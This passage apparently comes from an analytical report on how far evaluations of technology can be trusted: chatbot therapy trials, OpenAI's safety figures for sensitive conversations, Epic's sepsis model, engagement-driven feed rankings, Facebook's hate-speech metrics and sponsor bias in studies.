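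Other comparisons are more favorable. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that social anxiety fell almost as much with feedback from an AI as with feedback from a human, although participants had expected more from a human. Therapist-supported online therapy for social anxiety already has good evidence behind it, so the similar results could mean that AI feedback is about as good as a therapist's, or that most of the benefit comes from the exercises. ReachMD describes a trial that compared an AI with face-to-face therapy and a control group. Three months after treatment ended, people who had used the AI were still less depressed and anxious than the controls, and reported higher well-being than those who had seen a therapist. However, Shroff's *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (2026) reports that a chatbot didn't help women during pregnancy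 or after birth.

The measured benefit of health apps depends heavily on the comparison group. *The efficacy of smartphone-based mental health interventions for depressive symptoms* (Firth et al., 2017) pooled 18 randomized trials. Apps reduced depression by 0.56 SD compared with a waiting list or no treatment, but by only 0.22 SD compared with an active control. If one SD is 5.5 points on the PHQ-9, those reductions are 3.1 and 1.2 points. *Mobile phone-based interventions for mental health* (Goldberg et al., 2022) reviewed 14 meta-analyses and also found that effects tended to be smaller when the comparisons were more demanding.

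The waiting-list figure can still be right, because someone who would otherwise get no help may well gain about 0.56 SD, even if much of that gain comes from attention and hope. The active comparison is more useful to a health service choosing between an expensive chatbot and a free workbook.

Most of those trials predate modern chatbots, and the meta-analyses of chatbots are less consistent:

- A 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials, which *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) summarizes, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 SD and anxiety by 0.19 SD. Three months later there was no substantial effect on either.
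- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a reduction of 0.40 SD in depression but essentially none in anxiety (0.03 SD).
- *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a reduction of 0.43 SD in depression among adolescents and young adults. The effect was clear for older chatbots that follow rules or pick from stored replies. For generative ones, which write their own, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

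The strongest evidence is for a kind of chatbot that fewer and fewer people use. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) covered a review of generative AI in November. The review found modest reductions in depression, but the trials were too weak to show that the technology caused them.

### General chatbots and users in distress

Far more people in distress talk to a general chatbot than to Therabot. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

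OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5, then its main model, had cut the rate of substandard responses in real conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI had set its standards by working with more than 170 mental-health experts on written guides to good and bad responses. It then had clinicians compare the new model's answers in difficult conversations with those of GPT-4o, an older model, and used automated graders to score the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on test conversations.

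| Topic | Fewer bad responses than GPT-4o, as clinicians judged | Responses meeting the standard, as automated graders judged |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 92%, up from 27% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 91%, up from 77% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 97%, up from 50% |

The rise from 27% to 92% means bad responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%. The clinicians' 39% is much smaller. The two figures use different older models as the baseline, so they can't show that the automated graders were too generous, but seeing only the 92% would give a reader a more favorable impression than seeing only the 39%. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgments, which suggests that the right answer is often debatable.

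The 65% to 80% reduction is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't say what rate it started from. If 3% of responses in suicidal conversations had been bad, a 65% cut would leave about 1%. If 1.2 million people each had one such conversation a week, that would be around 12,000 bad responses a week. A starting rate of 10% would leave about 42,000. The 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm in the table doesn't show the rate in actual use, because OpenAI chose those test conversations for their difficulty.

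All of these figures measure the quality of a response's text, not whether the person then called a hotline, told a friend, or closed the chat and felt worse. A reply can follow every clinical guideline and still fail to help the person who reads it. The figures also depend on OpenAI's software detecting distress, and the company warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in how it measures them can shift the estimates considerably.

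Shortly after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to both the original GPT-5 and GPT-4o. In *The Illusion of AI Safety*, it judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI replied that the test predated its October improvements. In November, Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory tested ChatGPT and three rivals while posing as teenagers. The chatbots often handled a single explicit mention of suicide well, but did worse in long conversations where the warning signs emerged gradually. OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. Both findings could be right if the conversations differed enough, but only an evaluator with access to both sets of conversations could check.

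OpenAI said in October that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models, and it has published scores for them since GPT-5.1. The scores make it easier to notice if a new model gets worse, but OpenAI still writes and grades the tests. The outside tests covered models that OpenAI has since replaced.

Researchers can get closer to measuring outcomes if users share their own records. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), 766 people in the US, UK and Canada donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts. The researchers labeled 6,639 of the 187,093 conversations as being about mental health. OpenAI controls neither the questionnaire nor the analysis. A link between depression and a style of conversation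 wouldn't show which caused the other, but repeating the questionnaire could show how users' symptoms change over time.

### A hospital alarm that outsiders tested

Epic, whose software holds the medical records of much of the American population, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported the model's accuracy as an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Outsiders were able to get the data to check this figure, but hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone independent had published a large test of it.

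In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alarm setting they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight alarms was for a patient with sepsis.

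Part of the gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and on when doctors began treatment. Because the model used doctors' antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, it could score well by "predicting" sepsis that a doctor already suspected. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later Michigan study, found an AUC of 0.87 when it counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when it counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did little better than chance on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

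Epic disputed the 2021 findings, partly because hospitals can adjust the alarm setting. In 2022 it released a revised model that uses a more standard definition of sepsis and relies less on antibiotic orders. It also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. The Michigan results therefore don't apply to the newer version, and a hospital that trains its own copy needs its own test on patients whose records weren't used in training.

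## Does higher engagement mean a recommender serves its users?

Higher engagement is weak evidence that a recommender serves its users. People tend to spend more time on things they like, but they also spend time on things they later wish they had skipped, and a count of minutes or clicks includes both. In one large experiment described below, a new ranking raised likes, comments and similar actions by about 11%, but its users reported worse experiences.

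### The case for counting engagement

Using Instagram is voluntary, so if people come back to the feed every day, and stay longer after the company changes it, the simplest explanation is that they like it better. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, and call this revealed preference. Choices have some advantages over survey answers, because they take up people's time, are recorded for every user, and are harder to misrepresent. Someone may say in a survey that she wants documentaries and then watch cooking videos every evening, and her survey answer isn't obviously the better guide to what she wants.

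Personalized feeds clearly keep people on a platform longer. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced users' personalized posts with randomly chosen ones. Over a month, time spent on the platform fell by 35%, or around five minutes a day, among active users who read and watched posts in Hindi.

Personalization also shields some people from posts they don't want. Users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts saw about 10 with their normal feed and 13 with a random one. But the users most interested in toxic posts shared 34% fewer of them once the software stopped supplying them.

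We would expect a 35% fall if personalized feeds were much more enjoyable than random ones, but also if they were much harder to stop watching.

### How a longer session can be worse for the user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want the host to refill it or may hope the host takes it away. The host can't tell which the guest wants just from the number of chips eaten.

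Their model turns this into arithmetic. A user watches one item after another. Each item gives her an average value of v until she has had enough, and nothing after that. Watching any item costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that she still wants more. There is also a probability p that impulse carries her on to the next item before she has thought about whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. For each visit, this gives:

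items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items she watches while she still wants to, and the second covers the extra items she watches on impulse. These extra items lengthen the session but reduce her benefit.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, and impulse plays no part. She watches 10 items on average and comes out 5 units ahead. The company then tries some changes:

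| Content | Items she wants | Items on impulse | Session length | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer (q = 0.93) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19, if she came | −4, so she stays away |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but one raises her benefit from 5 to 7 and the other cuts it to 1. An A/B test that measured session length would score them as equally successful.

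If the company kept making the feed harder to stop using, sessions would lengthen until they reached 15 items, when her benefit would be zero. Beyond that point she would quit, which would also explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the setting that maximizes session length leaves the user with no benefit. If more moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement is a good guide to the user's benefit only up to a point.

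The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it can observe what they do but not how much they benefit. Advertising income could make the problem worse, but the problem would exist without it.

In the model, a return visit shows that the user benefits, because she decides on reflection whether to open the app and correctly predicts how the visit will go. It doesn't show how much she benefits, since a user whose benefit is 1 returns just as reliably as one whose benefit is 7. Real people also open apps out of habit or because of a notification, and they misjudge how long they will stay, so they could return every day and still be worse off.

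This is theory, so it can show that engagement and benefit to users may diverge, but not how often they do. Learning how often requires asking users whether they benefit or measuring how they are doing.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined this question in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed software that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown.

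Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author seemed, how it made them feel, and whether it was about politics. If it was, they also rated whether it attacked the other side and how it changed their view of that side. Finally, they gave their stated preference by saying whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

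| Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 SD more | 0.75 SD more |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 SD more | 0.37 SD more |
| Readers wanting to see such tweets | 0.06 SD more | 0.18 SD less |

Political tweets in the engagement ranking were also 0.24 SD more hostile to the other side and left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about their opponents. The engagement ranking made readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, since Twitter tested its rankings partly on whether users came back.

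Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. When asked, people also preferred the engagement ranking for tweets in general, though barely. For political tweets they preferred the chronological ranking, so Twitter's engagement figures were misleading about what its users wanted there.

One reason is probably that hostile posts get replies. In "Bringing People Closer Together" (2018), Facebook described a new ranking that would give comments and reactions more weight than passive use. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents were especially likely to draw comments and reactions, above all angry ones. The change may therefore have pushed such posts up the feed.

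A second independent study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that the ranking also favored posts from like-minded accounts. For far-left users, it made posts from far-left accounts they followed about 22% more visible.

An obvious alternative is to rank by stated preference. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the 20 or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and made readers happier.

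The feed also had a drawback. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. People seem to dislike hostility more when it is aimed at their own side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't see more tweets from their own side.

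The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so it is weak evidence about a feed that could draw on millions. Those millions may include plenty of civil posts from the other side that people would like to see. The audit covers only two weeks, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it first showed them.

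### Changing the feed without the company's permission

Milli and colleagues compared two feeds but didn't change what anyone saw in daily use. Other researchers have changed people's daily feeds with a browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to their web browsers. When a volunteer opens a feed, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear and sends their text to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them. The browser then displays the posts in the new order.

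Researchers don't need the company's agreement, and they choose who gets which feed. The extension also logs time spent, clicks and likes. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, points out that researchers can use this data to work out what a change would cost the company as well as how it affects users. But the method doesn't work in phone apps, where most people use social media, and researchers can rank only the posts they can access.

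In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to study 1,256 people on X for a week in the summer before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. Participants saw fewer of these posts, more of them, or their normal feed. The reduced group saw about 91% fewer.

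The study measured affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the other party. Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than a control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were also 5 points out of 100 less angry and almost 4 points less sad. These differences in mood had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants hadn't noticed that the extension affected their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers hoped for.

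In this version of the study, the differences in engagement (visits, time spent, likes and reposts) were all small enough to be due to chance. According to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the final version found that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they responded at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. The two versions' results are compatible, since a small drop is easy to miss with so few people.

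A company that looked only at engagement would have seen no change or a slight drop from a feed that made its users less angry.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method on a much larger scale. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension altered the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Three of these came from a competition between research teams, and two used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study.

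- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced about a fifth of the feed, starting with the most political posts, mainly with posts that defy expectations, such as a Republican arguing a typically liberal position.
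- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find worthwhile.
- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The team preregistered the study, which means that they published their outcomes and method of analysis before each ranking went live. They named ten main outcomes:

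- dislike of the other party
- empathy with the other party
- support for political violence
- beliefs about the other party's support for violence
- knowledge of the news
- wellbeing
- negative emotions
- meaningful connections online
- other experiences on the platforms
- use of the platforms

They also planned to combine all five rankings for the main result, which made it harder to highlight whichever one happened to do best.

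Combined, the rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 SD, enough to move a typical person by about one percentile. Participants had rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other on the 100-point scale, and this gap narrowed by 1.5 points, though this change could more easily be due to chance (p < 0.1). Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so 1.5 points would undo two and a half years of growth. That comparison is correct, but it makes the effect sound larger than describing it as a 1.5-point drop in a 40-point gap.

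They found no change in wellbeing, which they measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in the past two weeks. The estimate was −0.003 SD, and the margin of error rules out an average change of more than about 0.04 SD in either direction. Empathy, news knowledge and attitudes to violence didn't clearly change either. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose slightly.

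People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. This index combined answers about whether users had learned something useful, connected with someone, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The results for each ranking are more informative:

| Ranking | Dislike of the other party | Reported experience | Likes, comments and other actions per day |
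|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 0.042 SD lower | No clear change | No clear change |
| Challenging Stereotypes | No clear change | 0.064 SD worse | 0.64 more |
| Diverse Approval | No clear change | No clear change | 0.55 fewer |
| Add News | 0.044 SD lower | 0.068 SD worse | No clear change |

Participants averaged about six actions a day, so Challenging Stereotypes raised engagement by roughly 11%. A company checking only its usual figures in this test would probably have launched a ranking that users liked less. It would probably also have dropped Diverse Approval, which lowered engagement by about 9%, although users who saw that ranking reported an experience no worse than the control group's.

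The Add News ranking shows that users' ratings are also an incomplete measure. It reduced polarization as much as any other ranking but made people's experience worse. The team suspects that more news about the other side is a bit depressing. No metric can settle whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, because the answer depends on whether the feed is meant to give readers a good experience or improve the country's politics.

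Stray and colleagues report that, across all five rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. Desktop use was already low, so these are changes of about −7%, −11% and +11%. If X had already tuned its feed to maximize time spent, a ranking designed for another purpose shouldn't have increased it. The team concludes that a platform may be able to benefit society more without losing business.

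However, these figures may not cover all five rankings, because they almost exactly match the paper's separate results for the two bridging rankings. A simple average of the five individual estimates gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X and a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook. The paper's figure for X is therefore probably too high, but the general point still holds because four of the five rankings raised time on X. The exception, Diverse Approval, cut it by half a minute a day.

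The study has other limits. Participants still saw their normal feeds on their phones. More than 17,000 people installed the study's software, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and only 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates with and without the new rankings, so the losses probably didn't bias the comparison, but those who stayed may not be typical. About 62% leaned Democratic. The team had planned to report engagement as a share of posts seen, but a software fault prevented this, so they counted total actions instead.

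The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the change would reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians would adapt to what the new ranking rewards. This is plausible but untested, and people who post for attention might learn to imitate whatever the software counts as compassion. Some of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets users choose their own ranking.

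### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

The extension studies changed what people saw but not the platform's algorithm. If a company changes its feed, the algorithm also learns from how people respond, and the result can be the opposite of what the company intended.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted clips in which 28 celebrities gently told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. It ranked these clips slightly higher between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user after they had received one reminder.

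The average user gets about 400 recommendations a day, so the campaign changed at most one in 400, and usually none. Only 18% of the people assigned to the campaign ever received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

Yet in a sample of 200,000 users, total use rose by 2.2% in the campaign group and use between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. rose by 14.8%. On a platform where people typically spend 1.8 hours a day, 2.2% is a little over two minutes a day. After the campaign ended, total use stayed nearly 1% higher for six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

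Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected few reactions that could have corrected the mistake. The campaign showed them videos of a celebrity, many watched, and the recommender treated this as a sign of interest. After the boost ended, it kept recommending more of that kind of entertainment.

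Changes in the feed fit this explanation fairly well. Games, anime and sports took up a larger share of recommendations, while news, cars and books took up less. Before the campaign, Luo and colleagues had measured how often each type of video appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. The types that had appeared most often in those feeds gained the most. People also watched a larger share of what the software showed them in almost every category. Viewing didn't change for live streams, which the campaign didn't affect, or among people who never opened the app at night.

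Some details fit less well. Celebrity videos gained only 1.5% in share during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, whereas games gained almost 4%. And if the campaign affected only those who received a reminder because of it, their night use must have risen by about 93%, a very large response to one clip of under 30 seconds. Because the assignment was random and the sample large, the campaign very probably did increase use. But the researchers couldn't look inside the algorithm, so they inferred how the increase happened from the pattern of recommendations.

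Luo and colleagues describe the adapted feed as a better match for what users want. Their evidence is that people watched more of it, but this supports the claim only if engagement measures what users want. They had no data on sleep or on how anyone felt the next morning. The platform had launched the campaign because it considered late-night use unhealthy. By that standard the campaign failed, even though every engagement metric would have improved.

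### What happens when people stop

The most direct test of whether people benefit from a platform is to have some of them stop using it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' summary of such experiments, people who stop using social media don't appear less happy, and some appear happier.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and compared them with similar users who kept theirs. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, and their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Their political opinions became less polarized, but they also knew less about the news. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the others.

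People used Facebook for an hour a day even though it seems to have made them slightly less happy. It clearly had some value to them, since a typical user wanted about $100 to give it up for a month. The comparison left out people who wanted more than $102, so the result doesn't cover those most attached to Facebook. The gain in wellbeing was also self-reported, by people who knew whether they had left. A much larger study, run with Meta before the 2020 election, found smaller gains in mood of about 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook and 0.04 from leaving Instagram.

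These are average effects of leaving a platform altogether. They can't show which part of the platform does the harm, or whether a better feed would make people happier than no feed.

### How Facebook counted hate speech

A feed also serves its users by keeping harmful posts out, and companies publish figures on that too. In 2021 Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found about 97% before any user complained. This figure leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed, but many readers took it to mean that the software caught nearly all hate speech.

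Later that year Frances Haugen, a former employee, released thousands of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Says AI Will Clean Up the Platform. Its Own Engineers Have Doubts* (2021) reported employees' estimates that the automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views.

Both figures can be right because they have different denominators. Suppose people publish 100,000 hateful posts that each get the same number of views. Facebook removes 4,000 of them, of which its software found 3,880 and users reported 120.

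share of removed posts that software found = 3,880 / 4,000 = 97%

share of all hateful posts that Facebook removed = 4,000 / 100,000 = 4%

The other 96,000 posts stay up, and they don't appear anywhere in the 97%.

The higher figure can rise as moderation gets worse. If Facebook made it harder to report a post, and removals after user reports fell from 120 to 20, the software's share of removals would rise from 97% to 99.5% even though 100 more hateful posts stayed up. According to the Journal, Facebook had cut the time its staff spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made changes that reduced the number of complaints.

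Facebook replied that removals were the wrong measure, because it also limits the reach of many suspect posts without deleting them. It preferred prevalence, the share of all views that are of hate speech, which it had begun to publish in late 2020. Reviewers estimate prevalence by labeling a sample of what users saw. By mid-2021 it was about 5 views per 10,000, roughly half the level a year earlier.

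Prevalence is a much better measure, because it includes the hate speech that Facebook missed. But the company still decides what counts as hate speech and supervises the labeling. Prevalence can also fall without Facebook removing any hate speech. If users see 500 hateful posts among a million and then watch enough additional videos to double the total, prevalence halves even though they still see 500 hateful posts.

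In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful content and said that its software would stop searching for less serious violations unless a user reported them. Figures from before and after that date therefore can't be compared directly, and a fall in removals doesn't mean there is less hate speech. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta highlighted a drop of about half in enforcement mistakes in the United States. But a company that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals, even if its judgment hasn't improved.

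## Does it matter who runs the evaluation?

It matters a lot on average. When developers run or pay for studies of their own education programs, the effects they find are about 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies of the same programs. But knowing who ran or paid for a study isn't enough to tell whether its result is right, because some companies publish results that hurt them and some independent research is very poor.

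### The developer effect

The figure of 1.7 comes from *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues' summary of their 2020 article. They analyzed reading and mathematics studies from the What Works Clearinghouse. In 2019, the Hechinger Report described a draft that covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies. A study counted as a developer study if the program's inventors, distributors or their employees took part, or if the developer paid an outside researcher to conduct it.

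Some kinds of study find larger effects no matter who runs them. Personal tutoring usually beats a curriculum for a whole class, younger children gain more than older ones, and small studies report bigger gains than large ones. Wolf and colleagues adjusted for such differences. They also compared studies of the same program, which addresses the objection that developers who commission studies might have better products. Only 18 programs in the draft had both developer-commissioned and independent studies, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The gap for those programs was 80% in the draft and 70% in the published analysis.

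Part of the gap may be real, because a company running a study may train teachers well and visit often, and an ordinary buyer may not get that support.

Say a district is choosing between a program with an effect of 0.15 SD in its developer's study and one with an effect of 0.12 SD in an independent study. Dividing 0.15 by 1.7 gives about 0.09, so the second program is probably the better choice. The ratio is an average and can't correct any single study, but it is a good reason not to take the two figures at face value.

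Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. Independent researchers usually have a government or foundation funder who expects a report whatever the results, while a company can decide not to release one. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that she suspects developers "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away".

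This could produce the whole gap even if every study were honest. Imagine a program with a true effect of 0.10 SD and a company that runs many trials of it, each with 200 pupils per group. Chance alone would scatter the results around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the company published only the better half, the average published effect would be

0.10 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.18 SD

That is 1.8 times the true effect. (The 0.8 is there because values in the upper half of a bell curve average 0.8 standard deviations above the middle.) No reader could find the error by checking the published trials, because the trials themselves are sound.

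### Sponsorship in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

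Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had a favorable result, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show a difference.

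The Cochrane ratios can't be compared directly with Wolf's 1.7, because they describe how many studies came out in the sponsor's favor and Wolf's figure describes how large the effects were. A company could inflate every effect by 70% without making any unfavorable study favorable.

The usual quality checks didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomizing patients or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). A reader using a standard checklist would therefore have rated them at least as highly as the independent studies. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the checklists miss an industry bias. Another possible explanation is that companies mostly pay for large trials of products that already look promising. Wolf's comparison within programs is less open to that explanation, but it includes far fewer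 studies.

### How honest studies come to favor a sponsor

A researcher makes dozens of reasonable choices in a study, and some favor the product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can benefit from these choices without anyone committing fraud.

Developers who evaluate their own systems can choose which outcome to measure. X, then called Twitter, studied whether notes written by other users reduce the spread of misleading posts. Its researchers measured engagement only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing was over. If a false post would otherwise get 10,000 shares, 8,000 of them before the note appears, and the note halves the remaining 2,000, the company can report a 50% reduction even though total sharing falls by only 10%, to 9,000. Developers can also write their own tests,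 which tend to show larger effects.

Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that excluded struggling readers from the treatment group if they didn't finish the program, but kept such readers in the control group. Suppose each group has 100 pupils, of whom 20 struggling readers average 40 points and the other 80 average 65, so both groups average 60. Dropping the 20 struggling readers from the treatment group raises its average to 65, so a program with no effect appears to raise scores by 5 points. Wolf found similar exclusions in developer studies, including one that removed some pupils after random assignment. Such details are often in the fine print.

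**The comparison.** The maker of a therapy chatbot will usually get a better result against a waiting list than against a free workbook.

A company that checks its results as they arrive can stop the test when they look good. If a product has no effect, a single test at the usual threshold will wrongly show an effect 5% of the time. With ten evenly spaced checks and a rule to stop at the first success, the chance rises to about 19%. Studies of harm can also stop too soon. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that a few weeks away from social media is unlikely to reverse polarization or depression that built up over years, so short experiments may miss the harm.

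Meta's researchers once used a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1) when reporting a benefit to wellbeing. In a study of the 2020 election, academics working with Meta found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before a correction for testing many outcomes and 0.076 after it, so they didn't count the result as significant, though it would have met the wellbeing study's threshold. The correction was good practice, and different teams made the two decisions. But if researchers routinely apply stricter standards to harms than to benefits, the published record will favor the product.

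Technology companies collect evidence about harm in their ordinary business, and confidentiality agreements usually stop employees from sharing it. Four Meta staff members gave Congress documents to support allegations that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They also said its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather some sensitive data. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

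Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Hate speech was also falling on other platforms at the time, so the drop may have been part of a general decline rather than a result of the ban. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on failed measures against hate speech, though the company has presumably tried some.

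A company can also influence research by choosing whom to fund, without interfering in any study. Suppose half of the researchers in a field prefer short experiments, which rarely detect harm, and half prefer long ones, which sometimes do. If the company funds only the first half, those researchers will publish more, get better jobs and train more students. The field's conclusions can then shift even if no researcher changes their views or methods.

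### Industry ties in social media research

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked how often readers could know. They collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for links between the articles' authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

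A link counted if at least one author had worked for one of these companies, received its funding or collaborated with its employees. It also had to fall within the three to five years that the journal's disclosure rules cover.

| | Share of the 295 articles |
|---|---|
| Had a tie that the rules covered | 49% |
| Showed a tie somewhere in the article | 20% |
| Declared a competing interest | 13% |
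| Listed a company employee among the authors | 8% |

Among the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The 49% depends heavily on counting an article if any one author has a tie. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one. If ties were spread at random, about half of all articles with three authors would still include at least one such person:

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51

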